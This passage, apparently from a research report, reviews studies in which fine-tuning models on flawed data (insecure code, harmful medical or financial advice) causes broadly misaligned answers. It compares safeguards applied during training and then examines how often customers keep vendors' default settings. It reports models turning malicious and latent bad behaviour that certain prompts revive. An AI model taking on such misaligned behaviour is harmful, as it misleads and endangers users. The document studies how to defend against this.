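| Qwen3.5-397B, Tinker | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code left the OpenAI models as aligned as before, but it lowered Qwen3's alignment score by 11 points, about a third of the drop after insecure code. Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after secure code, so its answers often barely made sense. The Tinker runs used LoRA with a rank of 32, a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.0002, which is no higher than Thinking Machines Lab's formula would give for a Llama model of similar width. The learning rate may still have been too high for these jobs, or the Qwen models may be more fragile. Costa and Vicente didn't vary the rate for this dataset, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

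### Training less on the same data

Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on the insecure code at 0.03 times OpenAI's default learning rate. On their ten-point alignment scale, the gap between the insecure-code model and its control shrank by about 76%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. The model kept 97.7% of its skill at writing insecure code. They tried only one reduced rate, so others may work better.

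The researchers suspected that misalignment appears late, after the model has mostly learned its task. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and saved copies along the way. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three other models did in one. For each of the seven affected runs, the researchers identified the latest copy that was not significantly worse aligned than its control. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. The two lowest figures were 75% and 87%.

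For DeepSeek-V3.1, the latest safe checkpoint came from step 8. An OpenAI customer who trained for one epoch could not have gone back to a checkpoint that early, because OpenAI keeps checkpoints only from the end of each epoch. Most customers would also have had no reason to look for one, since the task score was still fine at step 40.

"Not significantly worse" is also a fairly lenient standard, because a test with 720 answers can miss a small amount of harm. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two of the early copies with system prompts that invited bad behaviour. The early copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and about twice as often as the control, so stopping early had mostly hidden the problem. Stopping early worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early copy gave 45% misaligned answers,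 compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the control.

Early stopping failed when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned by the time training loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual total drop. This makes sense because advice that endangers patients is close to the behaviour that the alignment questions test for, so a model can't learn much of it and stay safe.

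In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, some falling smoothly and some rising and falling in cycles. They wanted to find a run that had learned the data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned. The apparent differences between schedules shrank towards zero as the researchers evaluated more test answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

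On this evidence, a lower learning rate works because the model learns less from the flawed data. The GPT-4o result fits this explanation if loss keeps falling after the customer's task score levels off, since ending the run at that point would sacrifice little that the customer would notice. A vendor that lowered its default rate would therefore protect customers whose flawed data have little to do with questions of harm, like the insecure code, but would do much less for those whose data contain bad advice.

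### Adapters, full training and reinforcement learning

Drake and Eberstadt found less misbehaviour with larger adapters, even though the largest fitted the training data best. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with LoRA adapters of four sizes. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced 0.3%, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 adapters over the same four repetitions.

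The proposed explanation is that a small adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general "bad character" that the model already contains from its original training. Such a character would write insecure code, among other things. With a larger adapter or full training, the model can learn the coding habit separately.

The pattern does not always hold. Smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment at any rank, and one of five repetitions on the 32B model produced almost none with LoRA. When Drake and Eberstadt switched the data to harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning made about 22% of the answers misaligned. Still, rank 8, which is Oracle's default, produced more than five times as much misalignment as rank 64 in this experiment. Oracle's customers train other models, so this result is mainly a reason to run the comparison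 on those models.

Comparisons between ranks are also easy to misread. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the rank-1 runs used a learning rate of 0.00002 and an alpha of 256, while the rank-32 runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and an alpha of 64. With ordinary LoRA scaling, the effective learning rate was 256 times higher in the rank-1 runs. A difference in results between the two sets of runs could therefore come from the rank, the effective learning rate or both.

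Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini on an internal version of the company's RFT service, with graders that rewarded vulnerable code or inaccurate advice. The model gave no misaligned answers before training, but misalignment appeared afterwards. One run on health advice collapsed without learning the task, while the remaining models learned to earn the full reward.

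Misalignment can also pass from one model to another. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a misaligned "teacher" model to train a "student" model on harmless prompts. In one version, the student wrote all the training answers and the teacher only rated each token. The data therefore contained no text from the teacher, and a vendor that screened it would have found nothing wrong. The student still became misaligned, more strongly than when it learned from the teacher's answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

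### Five safeguards a vendor could add

Lower learning rates and shorter runs limit misbehaviour only as a side effect. A vendor could also build protection into every customer's run. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five ways to build in such protection on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. For flawed data, they used the insecure code and three sets of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice.

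They also trained models on three harmless tasks to measure how much each safeguard hinders legitimate customers. The first was arithmetic with redefined symbols, so that a plus sign might mean "multiply". The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In the third, they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on school mathematics. All figures in the table are percentages. The first three columns average the results for the four flawed datasets, and the last three show correct answers on the harmless tasks.

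| Safeguard | Misaligned, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Incoherent, 7B | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Distance penalty on internal features | 18.8 | No result | 17.8 | 29.4 | 39.5 | No result |
| "Evil" persona vector | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
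| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random extra data, 5% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected extra data, 5% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 40.3 | No result |

Apart from mathematics, each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. The unprotected models may also be worse than those a typical hosted job would produce. Kaczér and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a LoRA variant that divides alpha by the square root of the rank. That gives an effective rate of about 0.0011, about 14 times the default in SageMaker's multi-turn product, though that product uses reinforcement learning.

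Adding a **KL penalty** to supervised fine-tuning discourages the model from moving away from the original. Vendors don't normally list this setting for supervised fine-tuning. The training program calculates the penalty on the customer's own examples. With LoRA, it doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory, because switching off the adapter restores the original. The penalty removed more than 90% of the misaligned answers and almost all of the incoherent ones.

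The KL penalty also stopped the model from learning redefined arithmetic at all. When a plus sign means "multiply", the original model assigns a very low probability to the right answer, and the penalty discourages such answers. Performance improved slightly on the Faroese task, which was also new to the model, so Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would cause problems for real customers. They also cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty. A vendor that used the penalty would therefore have to keep it on if a customer trained the same model again.

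**Distance penalty.** The program penalises the squared distance between the model's internal values and those of the original at every fifth layer, instead of comparing output probabilities. This had practically no effect on misalignment. Results hardly changed between coefficients of 0.01 and 1.0, the largest the researchers tried, so the penalty may have been too weak throughout.

To find the persona vector, the researchers have the model answer the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, then take the average difference between its internal activations. During training, they add this vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards evil. The flawed examples then put little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. After training, the researchers remove the vector, and the model behaves fairly well.

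Adding the vector worked best against misalignment, especially on the 32B model. But in reinforcement learning, it lowered mathematics accuracy to 38.3%, well below the model's 66.3% without fine-tuning. This is probably because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning, so the vector distorts the text the model learns from.

Subtracting the vector during training, instead of adding it, can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the bad character while training them on harmful medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% on the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% on the 7B one. This is the result to expect from the argument for adding the vector, since the weights have to compensate for the steering. A single vector also may not suit every customer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, removing a direction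 taken from an insecure-code model made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, whereas removing the medical model's own direction helped.

**Inoculation prompt.** The vendor puts the sentence "You are an evil, malicious assistant" before the customer's examples during training and leaves it out afterwards. The model can then learn to link the bad answers to the instruction instead of changing its default behaviour. This cut misalignment by 85% on the 32B model but by only 39% on the 7B one, and it did not reduce performance on the harmless tasks. Drake and Eberstadt got a larger reduction with the insecure code on their 32B model, where misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the bad behaviour stays latent and that certain prompts can bring much of it back.

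**Extra data.** With this setting, the vendor mixes general instructions and good answers into the customer's file. For a file of 6,000 examples, adding 5% means 300 more. When Kaczér and colleagues drew the added examples at random from the harmless part of a public dataset, misalignment on the 7B model fell by almost 90%. As they added more data, misalignment kept falling but the answers became less coherent. Having the original model write the added answers largely avoided this loss of coherence, which resembles Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers damages it less.

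### Choosing the extra data

The version that Kaczér and colleagues recommend selects the examples. They first train several models to be misaligned, using flawed data from other fields than the customer's. Then they calculate a score for each candidate example:

*score = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) ÷ loss of the aligned model*

Loss here is the average per token. The researchers describe the method as selecting by the gap in perplexity, the exponential of this loss. If the aligned model's loss on an answer is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is 0.5. If the losses are 2.0 and 2.2, it is 0.1. A high score means the answer is much more likely under the aligned model than under the misaligned ones, so training on it should counteract misalignment. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the tuned models less coherent,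 so the researchers dropped answers that opened with words such as "sorry" or "cannot".

For the 7B model, adding selected data led to less misalignment and better coherence than adding random data. The advantage was much smaller for the 32B model. With 5% extra data, random examples led to slightly less misalignment than selected ones on legal advice (3.2% against 4.0%) and security advice (5.3% against 5.7%). Selected data was clearly better only when the researchers added far more, up to 50%. Persona vectors left far less misalignment than either kind of data.

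The case for selected data is therefore that models trained with it still learned harmless tasks normally and the customer's flawed task in full. On the 7B model, about 36% of answers within the customer's own field were misaligned with or without the selected data, compared with 23% under the persona vector and 19% under the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues count learning the flawed task as a success, because they want a safeguard to prevent broad misbehaviour without blocking a flawed task that is narrow and relatively harmless, such as writing vulnerable programs to test a security scanner.

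A clinic that uploaded wrong medical answers by mistake would prefer the KL penalty. With selected data, its model would stop giving sinister answers about boredom but would still give patients dangerous answers, which the KL penalty would at least have reduced. The best safeguard therefore depends on whether the flaws in the data are deliberate, and the vendor usually can't tell.

Longer training can also undo a safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains a chosen set of the model's internal features during training. The method worked for one epoch, but misalignment came back when training continued. If a vendor tested such a safeguard on short runs and its automatic rule then set ten epochs for a small file, the customer might get little protection.

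Related methods aim to preserve refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, the best-performing method stores harmful requests with the aligned model's output scores for them, then trains the model to match those scores while it learns the customer's task. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, re-express the weights so that those most important for safety fall into a small group, and freeze that group. Freezing 10% of the weights this way cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-2 from 53.8% to 14.7%, while freezing 10% of the ordinary weights cut it only to 34.0%. Neither paper tests for misaligned answers to innocent questions, which a model can give even when it does well on refusals, as the insecure-code version of GPT-4o did.

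### What vendors switch on

Amazon comes closest to offering such a safeguard. Its Nova Forge service includes data mixing, which Amazon presents as a way to preserve a model's general ability during training on the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues' random mixture also consisted of general instructions not chosen for safety, so Amazon's mixing might reduce emergent misalignment without having been designed to. Askin and colleagues' results offer some further support for this. They trained already misaligned models on good answers from a single field and type of task, and almost every combination of field and task brought misalignment close to zero. But their models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen model needed more extra data than the smaller one, so only a test on Nova itself could show what share of mixed-in data would be enough.

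No vendor lists any of the five safeguards as on by default in the supervised fine-tuning settings compared earlier. This omission hardly matters for customers with sound data. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7B model on good answers without any safeguard, between 0% and 1.3% of its answers were misaligned. For customers with flawed data, the omission could affect alignment more than batch size or any learning rate within the usual range, since adding 5% selected data reduced the same model's misaligned answers from 18.8% to 1.0%.

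A vendor may use a safeguard without listing it, and Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI does. If OpenAI does protect models during training, this did not stop GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from becoming misaligned when Costa and Vicente trained them on insecure code.

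## How often customers change the defaults

A vendor's default settings affect a tuned model only if the customer keeps them. None of the vendors compared earlier publishes the share of jobs that run on default or automatic settings. The closest usage figure is in OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), which reports that "thousands of organizations" had trained "hundreds of thousands of models" since August 2023 but does not break the total down by settings.

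If "thousands" of organisations means fewer than 10,000 and "hundreds of thousands" of models means at least 200,000, the average organisation trained at least 20 models. A customer who trains 20 models has many chances to change the settings, but may keep them the same and retrain on new data. A few heavy users could also account for most of the models.

Repeated runs also make it unclear whether to count customers or jobs. Suppose 90 customers each run one job on the defaults, and ten others each run 20 jobs with their own settings. Then 90% of customers kept the defaults, but only 31% of jobs used them. Neither figure accounts for how many people use each model. A count of training jobs would give a student's abandoned test the same weight as the GPT-3.5 Turbo model that the hiring site Indeed fine-tuned to explain its job recommendations. Indeed's messages to job seekers grew from under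 a million a month to roughly 20 million.

### What researchers did on hosted services

Researchers who use these services often describe their settings, so their papers are the closest substitute for vendor data. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI and Llama-2 models to recognise sarcasm in political Reddit comments. They used OpenAI's default or recommended settings for the OpenAI models because of the cost of fine-tuning. For Llama-2, which they trained themselves, they tried every combination of four adapter ranks, three batch sizes, three training lengths, three levels of numerical precision and two model sizes, producing 216 models.

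The same two people kept the defaults on one system and searched widely on the other, so they clearly knew that settings could matter. Their best Llama-2 model classified 83.5% of the comments correctly, compared with 81% for the best fine-tuned OpenAI model, and the search may account for part of that lead. But all 216 runs used the same learning rate, the setting that had the clearest effect on refusals in the experiments described earlier.

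Cost may also have been a reason to keep the default settings in *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*. The researchers trained Curie, an older OpenAI model, on about 60,000 medical letters to write the closing summary of a patient's case. OpenAI's tools chose the learning rate and batch size. The fine-tuning cost about €500, so even the six-run sweep that Thinking Machines Lab suggests would have cost about €3,000.

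*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Polymer Property Predictions* varied the rank and alpha of a Llama 3 adapter between 16 and 128 and tried training lengths from 5 to 30 epochs. With GPT-3.5, the researchers focused on only one training setting, the number of epochs, which they varied between 5 and 10. They noted that OpenAI's service was convenient but gave them less control over settings.

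*Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction* describes tuning GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service and reports that the learning-rate multiplier was the only relevant setting the researchers could adjust. Microsoft's current documentation also lists batch size and epochs. The service may have changed since then, or the researchers may have considered the other two settings irrelevant. They may also not have known about them, in which case they would have left both at their defaults even though the settings were documented.

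In *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI models to sort the problem reports that software projects receive. They knew they could change the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier but kept the automatic values, which they described as optimised for the dataset. Those values were the same in every experiment, with a batch size of 1 and a multiplier of 2. OpenAI's rule may take the data into account and still choose the same values for similar files, but the researchers seem to have inferred more tailoring from the word "automatic" than their results showed.

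Some researchers did change the settings. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the team trained four open models with a known learning rate and wanted to train GPT-4o comparably. After preliminary experiments, they chose a learning rate multiplier of 0.25. GPT-4o then became warmer over the course of training in much the same way as the open models, which the team took as confirmation that the rates were close. This method partly compensates for OpenAI not disclosing its base rate, but it requires extra runs. The team left the other settings at their defaults.

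Customers who change a default don't always test the new value. In *Structured information extraction from scientific text with large language models*, researchers trained GPT-3 with a learning rate multiplier of 0.1, which they said they had not tuned. They used more epochs for larger files, with two for files of fewer than 64 examples and seven for files of 256 or more. By contrast, OpenAI's automatic setting in the weather job used ten epochs for only ten examples. In *Annotation of biological samples data to standard ontologies*, researchers used the same settings for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (six epochs, a batch size of 3 and a multiplier of 0.3), although the same multiplier can mean a different learning rate on each model.

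Customers who search for better settings can also end up close to the defaults. For *BACTA-GPT* (2025), researchers wrote 32 examples of clinical-trial designs, tuned the batch size and number of epochs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that a batch size of 1 and three epochs worked best. Three epochs on 32 examples amount to 96 examples processed, close to the hundred that OpenAI's automatic setting produced in the weather job. Microsoft's 0.2% rule would also give such a small file a batch size of 1. If the automatic values were the same, anyone counting only final settings would wrongly conclude that the researchers had never changed the defaults.

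These nine papers are not a random sample, so the proportion that kept the defaults is weak evidence of how often customers keep them. It isn't clear whether academic users change the defaults more or less often than ordinary customers. Academics probably know more about training than most companies that want a model for their help desk, and reviewers may ask them to justify their choices, but a company with a product to sell may have more money for repeated runs.

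### Reviews and surveys of machine-learning work

Systematic reviews cover more papers, but mostly papers about other kinds of models. *Systematic Literature Review on Application of Learning-based Approaches in Continuous Integration* (2024) covers 52 studies that applied machine learning to automatically building and testing software. Ten used their software library's default hyperparameters, four took values from earlier literature, and 11 tried values by hand. Another 14 didn't report what they did. The share using defaults could therefore be anywhere from 19%, if none of those 14 did, to 46%, if all of them did.

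That range is wide. Many of the models in such studies train in seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer, so trying another value is quick and nearly free. If a sizeable minority kept the defaults under those conditions, the share could well be higher when customers pay for every run.

Medicine has a similar reporting problem. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reviews AI tools for the meetings where specialists discuss cancer treatment. It found that only 3 of 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Temperature applies when a model is in use, not during training, so this doesn't measure how often people change fine-tuning defaults. But the poor reporting makes it less likely that anyone could work out that rate for medicine from published papers.

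Fine-tuning specialists don't always justify their settings either. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) examines papers that compare datasets by training a model on each. Researchers often chose the hyperparameters arbitrarily, and the paper's own experiments show that such choices can change which dataset appears better. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) checks whether researchers who proposed improvements to LoRA had also tuned ordinary LoRA. Some had tried only two learning rates, which didn't meet the paper's standard for tuning, and others had reused settings from earlier work.

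A value copied from an earlier paper acts much like a default, because the person running the job didn't choose it for that job, even though the vendor didn't set it. This makes it harder to divide customers into those who keep the defaults and those who decide for themselves.

Tuning appears much more common when researchers describe their own habits. Varoquaux's *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* summarises answers from authors at two leading machine-learning conferences. Response rates were 35.6% at one and 48.6% at the other. The vast majority of those with experimental papers had optimised their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. They typically adjusted three to five settings and trained fewer than 50 models. Most said they had also tuned the methods they were comparing against.

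Authors who tuned carefully may have been more willing to answer the survey, and its definition of tuning was presumably looser than the one in *Learning Rate Matters*. It is still the best evidence that people change settings when they have the skill and a strong reason to get the highest score. The result doesn't apply well to hosted services, though. Three to five settings is about what OpenAI offers for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but 50 runs at the price of the ophthalmology job would cost about €25,000.

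Research code suggests less tuning than the survey does. *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (Simon, Kolyada and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,000 code repositories that accompanied research papers and used any of three popular machine-learning libraries. Most of the available hyperparameters were left at their defaults, and those that researchers changed were usually set to a single fixed value. The tuning described in the papers also differed considerably from the tuning found in the code.

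The analysis shows that people ignore most of the settings they are offered, but not that they ignore the important ones. A library function may have twenty settings, of which two or three affect the result much, so a researcher who tuned those carefully would still leave most settings untouched. A fixed value in the published code could also have come from a search whose code the researcher later deleted.

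Experienced users seem more likely to change defaults. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) describes a pilot study that recorded participants' code as they worked on prediction tasks. Experts mostly set their own parameters when they created a model, while students tended to accept the library's defaults. Hosted fine-tuning appeals to people who don't want to run the training themselves, so its customers may include many whose experience is closer to the students'. This is only an inference, since no vendor describes its customers' experience in any detail.

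### Lessons from ordinary software

The most complete usage data come from software outside machine learning. For *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), Xu, Jin and colleagues obtained the settings of every customer running one version of a commercial storage system. The manufacturer's support system had recorded those settings weekly for a year and a half. For comparison, the researchers collected complete configuration files that users of the Apache web server and the MySQL database had posted online.

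| | Storage system | Apache | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | Many thousands | 168 | 260 |
| Settings studied | 412 | 90 | 221 |
| Settings that no user changed | 23.3% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Settings that fewer than 1% of users changed | 54.1% | 31.1% | 49.8% |
| Settings that more than half of users changed | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Configuration errors due to a wrongly kept default | 45.4% | 17.5% | 53.3% |

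The figures for the storage system are the most reliable because they cover all its customers on that version, whereas many of the Apache and MySQL users had posted their files because something had gone wrong. The last row comes from separate sets of reported problems, with 207 configuration errors for the storage system but only 40 and 45 for the other two.

Hosted fine-tuning has far fewer settings, so the 6.1% figure doesn't show that customers rarely change the learning rate. A customer with three fields to fill in might at least read the descriptions, which isn't practical with 412. Many of the settings that nearly every user changed also had no sensible default, because they described the user's own system.

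Knowing which settings people change is probably more useful. Xu and colleagues divided the settings into those with a visible effect, such as switching on backups, and those that control the software's internal workings. Users changed the visible ones much more often. In the MySQL files, for instance, every user kept the default block size for one of the database's caches.

By that standard, the number of epochs is a fairly visible setting, because its meaning is obvious and it changes the bill. Customers probably change a learning-rate multiplier or a beta less often, since these are harder to understand without knowing how training works. The polymer researchers' focus on epochs fits this pattern, though they also felt constrained by the service. If the pattern holds, customers are least likely to change the setting with the clearest measured effect on refusals.

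Customers who did change a numeric setting often chose from a few values. For 47.4% of the storage system's numeric settings, customers who changed the default used no more than five different values in total. Xu and colleagues suggest that people copy shared templates. Values in fine-tuning tutorials may spread in the same way.

The errors also show why customers keeping the defaults doesn't prove that they are satisfied with them. Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets, stored its data in a temporary folder by default. Some users kept that setting, and everything worked until the machines restarted and the data disappeared. Xu and colleagues think users tend to keep whatever works on the first run. A customer whose fine-tuned model has stopped refusing some requests would be less likely than the Hadoop users to notice the problem and report it.

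Applying their guidelines, the researchers calculated that the storage company could hide or remove 51.9% of its settings while affecting fewer than 1% of its customers. Vendors could use the same reasoning to offer fewer settings in simple fine-tuning products. However, when a setting is hidden, usage records can't show whether customers wanted to change it. The customer who started the forum thread *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters* had tried to set the learning rate and batch size and failed, and would have appeared in such records as someone who kept the defaults.

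### Customers who choose for themselves

Some customers do more than accept the defaults. In the same 2024 announcement, OpenAI described assisted fine-tuning, a service in which its technical staff worked with large organisations and could use hyperparameters and training methods that the standard service didn't offer. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company with more than 30 million subscribers, used the service to adapt GPT-4 to customer service. OpenAI reports that the tuned model was 35% better at summarising conversations and 33% better at recognising customers' intentions.

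Such projects involve deliberate choices, but the vendor's experts help to make them, so a customer who changes the defaults may still rely on the vendor's judgment. These projects were also few. OpenAI had met "dozens" of customers to assess their needs for custom models, while thousands of organisations used the standard service. However, a company as large as SK Telecom could put one model in front of a very large number of people.

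Other services, such as Tinker and SageMaker's serverless reinforcement product, require every customer to enter values for some settings. These settings have no default, so the useful figure is how many customers enter the value from the vendor's sample program.

This evidence makes it likely that most customers of simple, self-serve products keep the default learning rate on their first job, as most vendors advise. It is much weaker evidence about later jobs. Customers who aren't satisfied with their first model have a reason to experiment, and the average of 20 or more models per organisation could include many experiments. Estimates of 60% and 90% for the share of models in use that were trained with a default learning rate are both consistent with what is known.

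### The records that would settle it

A vendor could measure how often customers change the defaults by using records it probably already has. It would need the customers' original requests, because a multiplier of 1 in a finished OpenAI job record may mean that the customer entered 1 or left the setting blank.

For each setting and training method, the vendor could publish the share of jobs in which the customer left the field blank, typed the default value, used the number from the vendor's sample program, or entered something else. It should also give these shares by customer and by model in use, weighting each model by the number of requests it receives. Separate figures for first and later jobs would show whether customers follow the advice to start with the defaults and then adjust them. For automatic settings, the range of values the service chose would show whether "auto" adapts to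 the data or gives nearly everyone the same number, as it did in the issue-classification experiments.

Comparing the figures from before and after a change to a service would help explain why customers keep the defaults. Until April 2024, OpenAI's customers could set hyperparameters only through code. OpenAI then added the fields to its website, along with a way to rerun a job from an earlier configuration. If far more customers changed their settings in the following months, many had previously kept the defaults because changing them was inconvenient. If the share hardly changed, cost, lack of knowledge or satisfaction with the results would be a better explanation. The comparison would need to allow for new customers who arrived at the same time.

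Percentages showing how often customers change the defaults wouldn't reveal anyone's training data, and a vendor could leave out groups small enough that a reader might identify a customer. The vendor may still not want competitors to know how its customers work. That concern should be weaker for OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service is closing to new jobs. Once it closes, OpenAI will have a complete record of how customers used it. Microsoft could publish matching figures for Foundry, which remains open.

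## What research on default effects predicts for fine-tuning

Until a vendor publishes such figures, the best evidence on how strongly defaults influence people's choices comes from economics and psychology. Researchers in those fields usually give two groups opposite defaults and compare what they choose, because some people who keep a default would have chosen the same option without it.

### Pensions and organ donors

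*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied American employees' 401(k) retirement savings plans. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that, in this study, half of new employees took part when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when the employer enrolled them and let them opt out. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few employees hired earlier had picked. Keeping the preset rate is a closer parallel to fine-tuning than enrolment is, because a contribution rate, like a learning rate, is a number that many people have no firm view about.

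In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared organ donation consent rates in two groups of European countries. In the first group, people become donors only if they register. In the second, everyone is a donor unless they object. The highest consent rate in the first group was 27.5%, in the Netherlands, and the lowest in the second was 85.9%, in Sweden. Countries differ in many other ways, so they also ran an online experiment in which they asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state, where they could change their donor status with a click. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% agreed. Participants who were given no default had to choose, and 79% of them agreed.

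Usage records can overstate the effect of a default. Among people whose default was to donate, 82% kept it, but 79% agreed to donate when simply asked. Similarly, if 90% of fine-tuning customers kept a default learning-rate multiplier of 1, some of them might have chosen 1 anyway. A vendor could measure the default's effect by giving a random half of its new customers a default of 0.5 and comparing how many in each half train at 0.5.

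A default can also change what people sign up for much more than it changes what happens later. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual organ donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, although consent rates differed several-fold. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that collect the organs.

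### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, more than half of whom were in one trial of green electricity tariffs in Germany. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

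The default had a clear positive effect in 46 cases and no clear effect in ten. In the other two, it made people less likely to choose the default option. The researchers attributed about 98% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than to chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller effects on environmental ones, and the researchers suggest that people may hold weaker preferences about products than about the environment. If so, fine-tuning customers are probably more like shoppers, because few of them care what the learning rate is, though they care a good deal about the resulting model.

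### Publication bias

Defaults are a kind of nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves all the options open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 (corrected from 0.45). Defaults had a larger average effect, 0.62. But the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that unsuccessful small studies weren't published.

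One of two reanalyses of the data, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), cut the average effect of all nudges to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for these nudges was almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. Using only the most precise result from each study raised the estimate to 0.23, and the evidence then favoured an effect by about three to one.

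Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They made an exception for defaults, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. That team's check for publication bias had suggested, unusually, that the missing results were large effects, but they advised caution about this finding.

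The corrections also depend on an assumption. Both reanalyses used models in which true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, but Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive. A bell curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and were never published. The published results would look much the same if most true effects were small and positive, with a few large ones. A method without the bell-curve assumption puts the average of the positive results at 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

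Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different studies at all. The objection is reasonable because one of the largest effects in the nudge data came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions, which has little in common with filling in a form for a training run.

Trials outside universities also tend to find smaller effects. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic papers but by only 1.4 in trials by two government nudge units. The government trials did not test true changes of default, so they give reason to distrust academic averages in general but do not measure the effect of defaults.

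Defaults probably still influence which settings people use for fine-tuning, since publication bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in Madrian and Shea's pension data. The size of the effect is unknown. The average of 0.68 is of little use as a forecast because the results behind it vary so much and none of the studies involved anyone training a model.

### What happens after the first choice

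Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as some early research did, would suggest that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Including later years, job changes and withdrawals reduced the estimate to 0.6%.

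Part of the difference arose because employees who were not enrolled automatically raised their own contributions over time and caught up. Many others opted out of the automatic increases. Across 21 firms, an average of 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third, though acceptance was about 60% in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. People who changed jobs often lost part of their employer's contributions, and many cashed out their savings.

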